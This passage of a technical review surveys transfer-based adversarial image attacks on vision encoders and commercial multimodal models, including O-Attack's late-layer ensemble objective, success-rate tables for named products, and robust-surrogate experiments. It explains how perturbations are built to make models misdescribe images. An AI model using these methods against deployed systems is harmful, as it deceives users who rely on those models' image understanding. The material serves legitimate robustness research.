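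Nie and colleagues used CKA to compare layers on 1,000 captioned photographs. In CLIP, several late image layers matched late text layers as closely as the final image layer matched the final text layer, and sometimes more closely. Some late layers of the largest surrogate also resembled layers of InternVL-3.5, an open multimodal model, more closely than its final layers did.

Their attack, O-Attack, therefore uses a block of late layers that CKA shows to be similar to the final one. This block covers the last four image layers of the two Base encoders and the last 15 of the largest. The attacker passes each layer's vector through the encoder's final projection, so that all of them can be compared in the same space. At every step, O-Attack also switches off a random share of each encoder's attention weights and neurons, up to 5–10% at first and 10–15% by the end, to vary the surrogates much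 as LL2S does. It scores ten random crops on all three encoders and minimises

−μᵥ + λᵥσᵥ² + α(−μₜ + λₜσₜ²)

μᵥ is the average similarity to the target image and σᵥ² its variance across crops and encoders. The terms with t do the same for text, using the similarity to a caption of the target minus the similarity to a caption of the source. The variance penalty favours agreement between the surrogates. Similarities of 0.7, 0.7 and 0.7 have the same average as 0.9, 0.9 and 0.3, but the second set has a variance of 0.08, so the attacker prefers the first.

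### Results on ten commercial models

Nie and colleagues tested the attacks on 1,000 image pairs with a budget of 16/255 and 300 steps. M-Attack, FOA-Attack and O-Attack used the same three CLIP encoders. M-Attack-V2, a later version of M-Attack with a fourth encoder, was the strongest earlier attack on average. The table shows success rates for six of the ten models.

| Model | M-Attack | FOA-Attack | M-Attack-V2 | O-Attack |
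|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 29.1% | 35.0% | 46.5% | 77.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 42.8% | 50.2% | 76.4% | 81.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 38.2% | 48.3% | 66.7% | 80.9% |
| Qwen 3.5 | 40.9% | 41.4% | 77.9% | 83.2% |
| MiMo V2.5 | 31.1% | 40.6% | 59.8% | 62.3% |
| Step 3.7 | 17.0% | 26.5% | 46.3% | 70.6% |
| Average of all ten | 36.2% | 44.0% | 65.5% | 77.1% |

O-Attack came first on all ten models, beating M-Attack-V2 by an average of 11.6 points. Nearly half of that average lead comes from GPT-5.4 and Step 3.7, and the lead on MiMo V2.5 is only 2.5 points. At least four of the models, including Qwen 3.5 and MiMo V2.5, have public weights, although the attack did not use those weights. The Gemini model is a small, cheap version.

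The perturbation budget has a large effect. Across six of the models, O-Attack averaged 81.4% at 16/255, 67.3% at 12/255 and 47.7% at 8/255. M-Attack fell from 39.7% to 12.2% over the same range.

The perturbed images also made the models answer more questions wrongly. On 300 photographs, the average accuracy of six models fell from 60.7% to 16.1%, although the attacker had not optimised for any of the questions.

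Nie and colleagues present the late layers as the main idea, but these account for only part of the improvement. Without late layers, text or random switching-off, the averaging and variance penalty reached 59.8% on the same six models, 20 points above M-Attack. Some of that gain presumably comes from using ten crops per step where M-Attack uses one. With text included, the late image layers raised the average from 60.7% to 71.2%, and random switching-off then raised it to 81.4%.

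That last gain depends heavily on the settings. Three other schedules for switching off parts of the encoders reached only 72.7–75.8%, at most 5 points better than switching off nothing. If the schedule was chosen using the models in the final test, the reported rates are somewhat too high.

All the surrogates in this comparison are vision transformers or multimodal models built on them, so the results can't show whether CNN surrogates would do better or worse against commercial models. FOA-Attack needs patch tokens, but cropping and the variance penalty would work just as well on a CLIP ResNet.

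### What counts as a success

A commercial model returns free text, so there is no label to check. In all of these studies, the victim model describes both the perturbed image and the target image, and a language model rates how similar the two descriptions are, from 0 to 1. Nie and colleagues counted scores above 0.5 as successes, while Li and colleagues used a threshold of 0.3. The rating model's instructions define a score between 0.3 and 0.5 as "same general theme but different descriptions".

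The choice of threshold strongly affects the success rate. When Li and colleagues repeated their test of M-Attack on GPT-4o with 1,000 images, the success rate was 86.8% at a threshold of 0.3, 61.4% at 0.5 and 5.6% at 0.9. The attack usually conveys the subject of the target scene but rarely all of its details.

An attack can also count as a success when the description still includes parts of the source image. In one of Nie and colleagues' examples, the attacker perturbed a picture of a motorboat to resemble sheep in a field. Several models described sheep looking out of a red vehicle, and some mentioned the brand name on the boat. Others called the picture surreal or digitally manipulated. Descriptions rarely agree by chance, since the weakest attack in the comparison had an average success rate of only 0.6%.

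### Disagreement between studies and later models

In an independent test from October 2026, Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy (*Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?*, 2026) ran the older M-Attack and FOA-Attack on 100 image pairs at 16/255, with the looser threshold of 0.3. Their results differ greatly from those of Nie and colleagues, as the next table shows.

| Attack | Claude Sonnet 4.6, threshold 0.5 (Nie and colleagues) | Claude Sonnet 4.6, threshold 0.3 (Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy) | GPT-5, threshold 0.3 (Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy) |
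|---|---|---|---|
| M-Attack | 42.8% | 9% | 96% |
| FOA-Attack | 50.2% | 20% | 92% |

A looser threshold should give higher rates, but the rates on Claude Sonnet 4.6 are much lower. The gap is too large to be chance, even with 100 images. The two groups may have used different surrogates or sent the images in different formats, and providers can change how they resize or compress an image before the model receives it. A reported success rate for a commercial model can be off by tens of points, so comparisons within one study are more reliable than comparisons between studies.

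Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy also propose VISTA, an attack that covers parts of the source image, records how an open model's description changes, and concentrates the perturbation on the regions that affect the description most. Without querying the victim, VISTA reached 93% on GPT-5 and 64% on Claude Sonnet 4.6. The choice of region seems to matter a lot on Claude, but on GPT-5, M-Attack did slightly better without it.

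In October 2026, Jia and colleagues tested IAU-FOA on newer models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and reported that it outperformed earlier attacks. O-Attack's average of 77.1% is for the models Nie and colleagues tested in 2026, and may not hold for later versions.

### Reasoning effort

Some commercial models can write out a chain of reasoning before they answer, and users can often set how much. Nie and colleagues tested GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 at five levels of reasoning effort and found that more reasoning gave no consistent protection, although it might be expected to help a model notice that the image doesn't fit its description. On GPT-5.5, O-Attack succeeded on 64% of images with no reasoning and 70% with high effort, a difference that may be noise.

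In earlier tests, attacks also succeeded nearly as often when the model reasoned before answering. M-Attack succeeded on 37% of images against Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 35% against the version that reasons first. VISTA's success rates against Claude Sonnet 4.6 were 64% without extended reasoning and 60% with it. Li and colleagues suggest that the reasoning takes place entirely in text, after the same vision encoder has produced misleading features.

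### Two networks that compute the same function

These results seem to conflict with other reports that image-based attacks rarely transfer between multimodal models. Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) offer an explanation in *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*. They argue that changes to a model's input can transfer, while changes to its internal representation transfer only if the two models' representations are geometrically aligned.

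They prove this for a simple case. The first network turns an input x into a vector φ(x) with H entries and computes the output f(x) = w · φ(x). The second network uses a transformed vector, Q⁻¹φ(x), where Q is any invertible matrix, and compensates with the weights Qᵀw. Its output is

(Qᵀw) · (Q⁻¹φ(x)) = w · φ(x)

The two networks therefore give the same output for every input, including a perturbed input x + δ, so an attack on the input always transfers.

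If the attacker instead adds δ to the internal vector, the first network's output changes by w · δ and the second's by w · (Qδ). For example, if w = (1, 0), δ = (1, 0) and Q rotates vectors by 90 degrees, the first output changes by 1. Qδ is (0, 1), so the second output doesn't change.

The strongest δ of a given length points along w, and the share of its damage that carries over to the second network is cos θ, where θ is the angle between w and Qw. For a random rotation Q, cos θ averages zero, and δ is as likely to help the second network as to harm it. The typical size of cos θ is about √(2/(πH)), or about 3% for H = 768. The chance that at least a fifth of the damage carries over is less than one in a million.

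Gupta and colleagues also tested the idea on ten ResNet-18s trained on CIFAR-10 in the same way except for the random seed. Pixel perturbations worked about as well on new networks as on the networks they were computed on. Perturbations of an internal layer worked much less well on new networks, although those computed at the first layer tested occasionally transferred. All ten networks had the same architecture, so differences in architecture can't explain the failures. However, the pixel budgets were very large (at least 0.25, or about 64/255 if pixel values run from 0 to 1), which makes transfer easier.

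Attacks did transfer between language models with closely aligned representations. Vectors optimised as part of one model's input worked on versions fine-tuned from the same original model, where the average cosine similarity between representations was above 0.9. They failed on independently developed models, where it was below 0.05.

### Why some image attacks fail to transfer

In 2024, Schaeffer and colleagues and Rando and colleagues each optimised images through whole multimodal models to control what the models wrote. The images seldom worked on other models. Gupta and colleagues attribute this to the vision encoder and projector, which turn the image into vectors before it reaches the language model. The image therefore acts more like a change to the language model's internal state than like text, its ordinary input. They found that no two of the models they compared had similar representations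 just after the projector. When they optimised the vectors at that point instead of the image, the attacks did transfer.

This stretches the distinction in the proof, since an attacker who changes pixels is changing the input. The goal of the attack seems to matter more, and the proof suggests why matching another photograph can succeed. Suppose the attacker changes the pixels until the first network gives the source and target the same vector, φ(x + δ) = φ(x_t). The second network then computes Q⁻¹φ(x + δ) = Q⁻¹φ(x_t), so the two images match there as well. If Q is a rotation, it preserves cosines, so a near match remains equally near. The attacker doesn't need to know which direction represents "cats" in the second network, because the target photograph supplies it.

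CKA also ignores rotations, so it equals 1 in this example, even though adding the same vector to both networks' representations would almost never have the same effect. High CKA is therefore a reason to expect image matching to transfer, but not arbitrary changes to the representation. Nie and colleagues caution that CKA alone does not guarantee transfer.

On this reading, O-Attack succeeds because it aims for an ordinary output, a description of a scene that the victim model's encoder appears to detect. The failed attacks aimed for text that no normal image would produce, so they depended on how one model's language network responds to unusual vectors. This remains a conjecture. Real networks differ by more than a rotation, as Gupta and colleagues acknowledge, and they studied only models that join a separate encoder to a language model. Testing both goals with the same surrogates and budget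 would show whether the goal explains the difference in success.

Even attacks that only try to disrupt the description can fail. Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Grounding-Driven Attack*, point out that such an attack succeeds only if the perturbation changes the output of the victim's encoder and that change then affects the answer. They compared the fifth of the image that mattered most to LLaVA-1.5 with the fifth that mattered most to CLIP's ViT-L/14. The overlap (shared area divided by combined area) was 0.112, almost the same as the 0.111 expected from two randomly chosen fifths.

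Even an attacker who has LLaVA-1.5's own image encoder, CLIP's ViT-L/14, may perturb regions that hardly influence the model's answer. Regions chosen by their relevance to a caption of the image overlapped more with those that do influence it, at 0.223. Zhang and colleagues concentrate the perturbation on the caption-relevant regions and report better transfer to both open and commercial models. However, their budget limits the average change per pixel, so pixels in the chosen regions can change by more than ε, which the usual max-norm limit would not allow.

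## Adversarially trained models as surrogates, and how transfer is measured

Two CNNs usually have similar training as well as similar architectures, so attacks could transfer well between them for either reason. Researchers can separate the two effects by testing transfer between an ordinarily trained (standard) version and an adversarially trained (robust) version of the same architecture. If architecture determined how well attacks transfer, they would transfer easily between the two versions.

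Two recent studies found that standard models are poor surrogates for attacking robust models, and that other robust models are better. But for attacks between robust models, one study reports errors on 87% of images and the other a success rate of about 6%. The studies used different budgets, victim models and images.

### Gradient alignment

Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, start from the linear approximation behind FGSM. Let g_s be the gradient of the surrogate's loss with respect to the image, and g_v the gradient of the victim's loss. Under a max-norm budget, the attacker changes the image by ε · sign(g_s), and the victim's loss rises by about

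ε · sign(g_s) · g_v

Suppose an image has three brightness values, the surrogate's gradient is g_s = (2, −1, 1), and the victim's is g_v = (1, 1, 1). The attacker raises the first and third values by ε and lowers the second by ε, so the victim's loss rises by ε(1 − 1 + 1) = ε. A white-box attacker, who has the victim's gradient, would raise all three values and increase the loss by 3ε, three times as much as the transfer attack.

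If the budget limits the ℓ2 length of the perturbation instead, this share is the cosine of the angle between the two gradients, which is 0.47 in the example. The cosine is the same whichever model is the surrogate, but the rise in the loss also depends on the length of the victim's gradient, so attacks can transfer much better one way than the other. Suppose the cosine between a standard and a robust model is 0.1, and the standard model's gradient has length 10 while the robust model's has length 1. An attack from the robust model then raises the standard model's loss by 0.1 × 10 × ε = ε, while an attack from the standard model raises the robust model's loss by only 0.1ε.

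A third factor that Demontis and colleagues identify is how much the surrogate's loss would change if the model had been trained on a different sample of the same data. Simpler models with smoother losses tend to be better surrogates, which is consistent with the overfitting that Dong and colleagues described for CNNs.

The linear argument is most reliable for small perturbations. At 16/255, an attack can end far from the original image, where the two gradients may have changed direction considerably.

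### Robust surrogates at 16/255

Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa (2025), in *Defense That Attacks*, adversarially trained 29 CNNs and 7 ViTs with a budget of 2/255. Their training method reduces computation by using each backward pass to update both the perturbation and the weights. They downloaded pretrained weights for the standard versions.

The transfer experiment used four small architectures as surrogates (three CNNs and ViT-Tiny/16) and eight larger ones as victims (seven CNNs and ViT-B/16). Each architecture had a standard and a robust version, making eight surrogates and 16 victims. The experiment ran the path-averaging attack MIG at 16/255 on 2,000 ImageNet photographs. The table gives the victims' average accuracy, so a lower number means better transfer.

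| Architectures | Robust to robust | Standard to robust | Robust to standard | Standard to standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN to CNN | 9.0% | 46.7% | 22.2% | 27.3% |
| CNN to ViT | 19.3% | 54.9% | 34.7% | 52.4% |
| ViT to CNN | 23.8% | 49.4% | 34.3% | 41.1% |
| ViT to ViT | 6.9% | 48.3% | 39.5% | 33.9% |
| All pairs | 13.16% | 48.09% | 26.58% | 32.88% |

(The main text of the study gives 11.95% for attacks from the robust ViT to the other robust ViT, but only 6.9%, from its detailed results, fits the overall average.)

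Replacing a standard surrogate with a robust one lowers a robust victim's accuracy by 35 points on average. Architecture has a smaller effect. Among robust models, a surrogate from the victim's own family (CNN or ViT) lowers accuracy by 12–15 points more than one from the other family. Training differences may explain part of this gap, because Awad and colleagues trained the CNNs with SGD and no augmentation, and the ViTs with Adam and random cropping.

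Robust surrogates help less against standard victims. The gain is largest when attacks transfer from CNNs to the ViT, where a robust CNN surrogate does about as well as a standard ViT surrogate. From ViT-Tiny to ViT-B, the standard surrogate works better than the robust one, although this comparison covers only one pair of architectures. The same is true between two closely related CNNs, where attacks made on the standard DenseNet121 reduce the standard DenseNet201's accuracy to 8.45%, compared with 11.95% for attacks made on the robust DenseNet121.

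Awad and colleagues suggest that robust models rely on the same visible parts of objects, so a perturbation that disrupts those parts misleads many models. In a picture of an ostrich, the pixels that mattered most to the robust DenseNet121 were on the bird's head, body and legs, while the standard version relied more on feather texture and background. The explanation is plausible, but a few such pictures aren't enough to show that it accounts for the transfer rates.

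### How robust the surrogate should be

*A Little Robustness Goes a Long Way* (2021) had already reported a weaker form of the advantage of robust surrogates. It found that slightly robust ResNet-50 surrogates greatly improved targeted transfer to standard models, including CLIP. Against adversarially trained victims, success kept rising as the surrogate became more robust.

A more robust surrogate may not improve transfer when every model in the comparison has a defence. *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025) ranked 68 defended CIFAR-10 models by their accuracy under AutoAttack and divided them into ten groups. One model from each group then served as the surrogate for nine attacks on the other defended models. The correlation between a surrogate's robustness and its transfer rate ranged from −0.5 to 0.5, depending on the attack, and the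 researchers concluded that robustness was not a significant factor. With only about ten surrogates, though, the test could easily have missed a moderate effect.

### One architecture with different training

Wang, Zheng and colleagues used a stricter test in *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026). They lowered the budget to 4/255 and used 500 images that every model in the comparison classified correctly without an attack. They took their robust models from RobustBench.

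PGD computed on a standard ResNet-50 fooled that model on every image but fooled a robust ResNet-50 on only 0.4%. The best of six attacks designed for transfer reached 2.2%. PGD computed on the robust model fooled the standard one on 5.6% of images. The linear argument predicts this asymmetry if robust models have smaller gradients, as Wang, Zheng and colleagues found they do.

A robust victim is hard to fool with any attack, so a low transfer rate doesn't by itself show that the two models have different weaknesses. Wang, Zheng and colleagues therefore also divide the transfer rate by the success rate of a direct attack on the same victim. A direct PGD attack fools the robust ResNet-50 on 32.2% of images, while the transfer attack from a standard ResNet-50 fools it on 0.4%, about 1% of the direct rate. From the same standard ResNet-50, PGD fooled a standard ViT-B on 1.4% of images. Direct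 attacks at this budget almost always succeed against ViTs without adversarial training, so the ratio for ViT-B is also about 1%, and the architecture shared by the two ResNets gave the attacker no visible advantage.

The next table shows PGD success rates among robust models at 4/255, with direct attacks in brackets.

| Robust surrogate | ResNet-50 | ConvNeXt-B | ViT-B | Swin-B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
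| ResNet-50 | (32.2%) | 1.4% | 8.4% | 3.6% |
| ConvNeXt-B | 6.8% | (14.2%) | 7.4% | 5.0% |
| ViT-B | 7.4% | 1.6% | (42.0%) | 5.4% |
| Swin-B | 7.0% | 2.2% | 13.6% | (32.4%) |

Transfer attacks succeed on 5.8% of images on average, about a fifth of the rate for direct attacks. The surrogate's family makes no difference when the victim is ResNet-50, since the two transformers work as well as the CNN ConvNeXt-B. Swin-B is clearly the best surrogate for ViT-B, but both robust transformers come from the same earlier study of adversarial training, so they may share a training recipe as well as an architecture.

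Specialised attacks lose their advantage when transferring between robust models. OPS, the strongest attack on standard models in this study, averaged 5.9%, practically the same as PGD.

Wang, Zheng and colleagues also directly measured how closely two models' gradients align. For each brightness value, they marked the gradient as clearly positive (+1), clearly negative (−1) or close to zero (0), then computed the cosine similarity between the two models' maps. On 100 images, the similarity was near zero between two standard models and between a standard and a robust model, but consistently positive between robust models.

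### Robust CLIP encoders in question answering

The same pattern appears when LLaVA-1.5 answers questions about images. Wang, Zheng and colleagues changed only its vision encoder, keeping the language model and the projector that feeds it. They compared OpenAI's CLIP with three adversarially fine-tuned encoders: TeCoA, which trains on labels, and FARE and SimCLIP, which train without them. All four encoders are ViT-L/14, so architecture can't explain differences in the results.

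| Encoder attacked, at 4/255 | CLIP | FARE | TeCoA | SimCLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | (35.0%) | 0.0% | 0.6% | 0.0% |
| FARE | 2.2% | (13.8%) | 7.0% | 11.6% |
| TeCoA | 0.8% | 6.4% | (13.8%) | 6.2% |
| SimCLIP | 2.4% | 11.8% | 6.0% | (12.8%) |

Attacks on the original CLIP never fooled the model with FARE. Attacks computed with FARE worked almost as well on SimCLIP (11.6%) as direct attacks did (12.8%), but transfer between TeCoA and either FARE or SimCLIP was about half as frequent. This suggests that transfer depends on the training objective as well as on whether the encoder is robust.

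The shared language model and projector may make transfer easier than it would be between separately built systems, but they are not enough on their own, since attacks on the original CLIP fail to transfer even with these parts shared.

### Budget and goal

Wang, Zheng and colleagues ran seven attacks with a standard ResNet-50 as the surrogate, both in the usual transfer setting (untargeted, at 16/255) and under stricter conditions. The table gives average success rates for three of the attacks on standard ConvNeXt-B, ViT-B and Swin-B models.

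| Attack | Untargeted, 16/255 | Untargeted, 4/255 | Targeted, 16/255 | Targeted, 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 6.2% | 2.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| MEF | 49.4% | 8.6% | 1.6% | 0.0% |
| OPS | 71.9% | 14.3% | 11.7% | 0.3% |

OPS remains the best attack throughout, but its success rate falls by four fifths when the perturbation budget shrinks to 4/255. The attacks still succeed on the surrogate itself. At 4/255, OPS fools ResNet-50 on 96.4% of images in untargeted attacks and 95.0% in targeted ones.

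Wang, Zheng and colleagues argue that high success at 16/255 can be misleading, because a large perturbation may damage an image so much that many models fail on it even if they share no weakness. But in their own results, PGD with the same budget causes errors on only 6.2% of images, so the size of the budget alone does not explain high success. The more structured perturbations from OPS and MEF could still hide or distort the object. Asking people to label the attacked images would help to distinguish such damage from a weakness that only the models share.

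At the larger budget, the choice of surrogate matters as much as the choice of attack. Plain PGD computed on a robust Swin-B fooled the same three standard models on 78.3% of images, more than OPS did when computed on ResNet-50. A robust surrogate isn't always necessary, since OPS computed on a standard ConvNeXt-B fooled the standard ViT-B on 92.8% of images, compared with 65.0% when computed on ResNet-50.

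Gradient alignment at the original image doesn't predict the result for the robust Swin-B very well, since alignment between standard and robust models was close to zero. A weakly aligned attack can still be effective if the victim has large gradients, and the gradients may also become better aligned as the image changes. The budget has a similar effect with the robust CLIP encoders. Attacks from FARE fooled LLaVA with the original CLIP encoder on 2.2% of images at 4/255 and 31.0% at 16/255, while the success rate of attacks from the original CLIP on LLaVA with FARE rose only from 0.0% to 0.4%.

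Transfer can also be high at 4/255. Wang, Zheng and colleagues tested defences that clean an image before it is classified. They computed an attack through one defence and applied it to eight others. The average success rate, which includes an undefended model, was 80.4%. But every system used the same ResNet-50 classifier, so the attacker had the gradients of a large part of each victim.

### Errors on clean images

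Many studies count an untargeted attack as successful whenever the victim model's output is wrong, even if it would have been wrong without the attack. This raises the success rate only slightly for an accurate model, but a lot for adversarially trained models, which are less accurate on clean images.

The February 2026 benchmark by Wang and colleagues uses this definition and includes an adversarially trained model among its victim models. The success rates of its 27 gradient-based attacks range from 7.5% to 68.4% against the standard ViT, and over a narrower range, from 39.7% to 49.7%, against the adversarially trained model. Iterated FGSM, one of the weakest attacks on the other models, reaches 39.7% on the adversarially trained one.

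The benchmark cites *Fast is better than free* (Wong, Rice and Kolter, 2020) for this victim. That paper's ImageNet models have clean accuracies of 60.90% when trained at 2/255 and 55.45% when trained at 4/255, so they misclassify 39.1% and 44.6% of images, respectively, without any attack. Wang and colleagues do not report which version they used or its clean accuracy on their images, but the 2/255 model's error rate would almost exactly explain the constant 40%.

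If the clean error rate is c and the reported success rate is r, the share of originally correct answers that the attack changes is

(r − c) / (1 − c)

assuming that images the model already got wrong stay wrong. With c = 39.1%, the reported 39.7% for iterated FGSM becomes 1%, and MEF's 47.6% becomes 14%. OPS falls from 60.9% to 36%. DRA, which retrains the surrogate so that its gradients follow the distribution of real images, has the highest reported rate, 70.8%, and still reaches 52% after the correction.

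Clean errors add little to targeted success rates, because they rarely match the attacker's chosen label. On the same adversarially trained model, all the targeted attacks except OPS succeeded on at most 0.3% of images. OPS reached 45.2%, more than twice its rate on VGG-16, and the benchmark gives no explanation.

Errors on clean images also affect the conclusions of Awad and colleagues, who report the victims' accuracy on all 2,000 images. The next table compares that accuracy with the victims' average accuracy on the clean images.

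| Surrogate and victim | Clean accuracy | Under attack | Points lost | Share of correct answers lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust to robust | 64.3% | 13.2% | 51.2 | 80% |
| Robust to standard | 78.3% | 26.6% | 51.7 | 66% |
| Standard to robust | 64.3% | 48.1% | 16.2 | 25% |
| Standard to standard | 78.3% | 32.9% | 45.4 | 58% |

Robust surrogates seem about twice as harmful to robust victims as to standard ones when harm is measured by accuracy under attack, but equally harmful to both when it is measured by percentage points of accuracy lost. Robust surrogates beat standard ones on every measure, though their advantage is fairly small against standard victims.

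Using only images that all the models classify correctly avoids the problem, but it can make the attack harder, because such images are probably easier than average and the models may classify them with a larger margin. Wang, Zheng and colleagues also didn't remove every clean error from their tests of image-cleaning defences. With DiffPure, accuracy without an attack was 95.2%, so errors caused by the defence itself may account for most of ordinary PGD's 6.0% success rate.

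### Why the two studies' figures differ

An accuracy of 13.16% under attacks between robust models is an error rate of 86.8%, while Wang, Zheng and colleagues report a success rate of 5.8%. Much of the difference comes from the perturbation budget. When they raised it from 4/255 to 16/255, the average success rate between robust models rose to 37.2% for PGD and 48.5% for OPS. Excluding errors on clean images also narrows the gap, lowering the 86.8% to about 80%.

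Differences between the victim models probably explain much of the remaining gap. Awad and colleagues trained their models at 2/255, so an attack at 16/255 is eight times larger than anything those models saw in training. A direct PGD attack at only 4/255 reduced their robust ResNet-50's accuracy from 60.6% to 13.2%, a loss of 78% of its correct answers. The robust ResNet-50 that Wang, Zheng and colleagues used lost 32.2% under PGD at the same budget, although their attack took 10 steps instead of 20 and their images were probably easier.

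The studies also used different transfer attacks and different pairs of architectures. Neither study varied these conditions one at a time, so we can't say exactly how much each contributes. Running the MIG attack on the RobustBench models, with the same images and several budgets, would answer most of that question.
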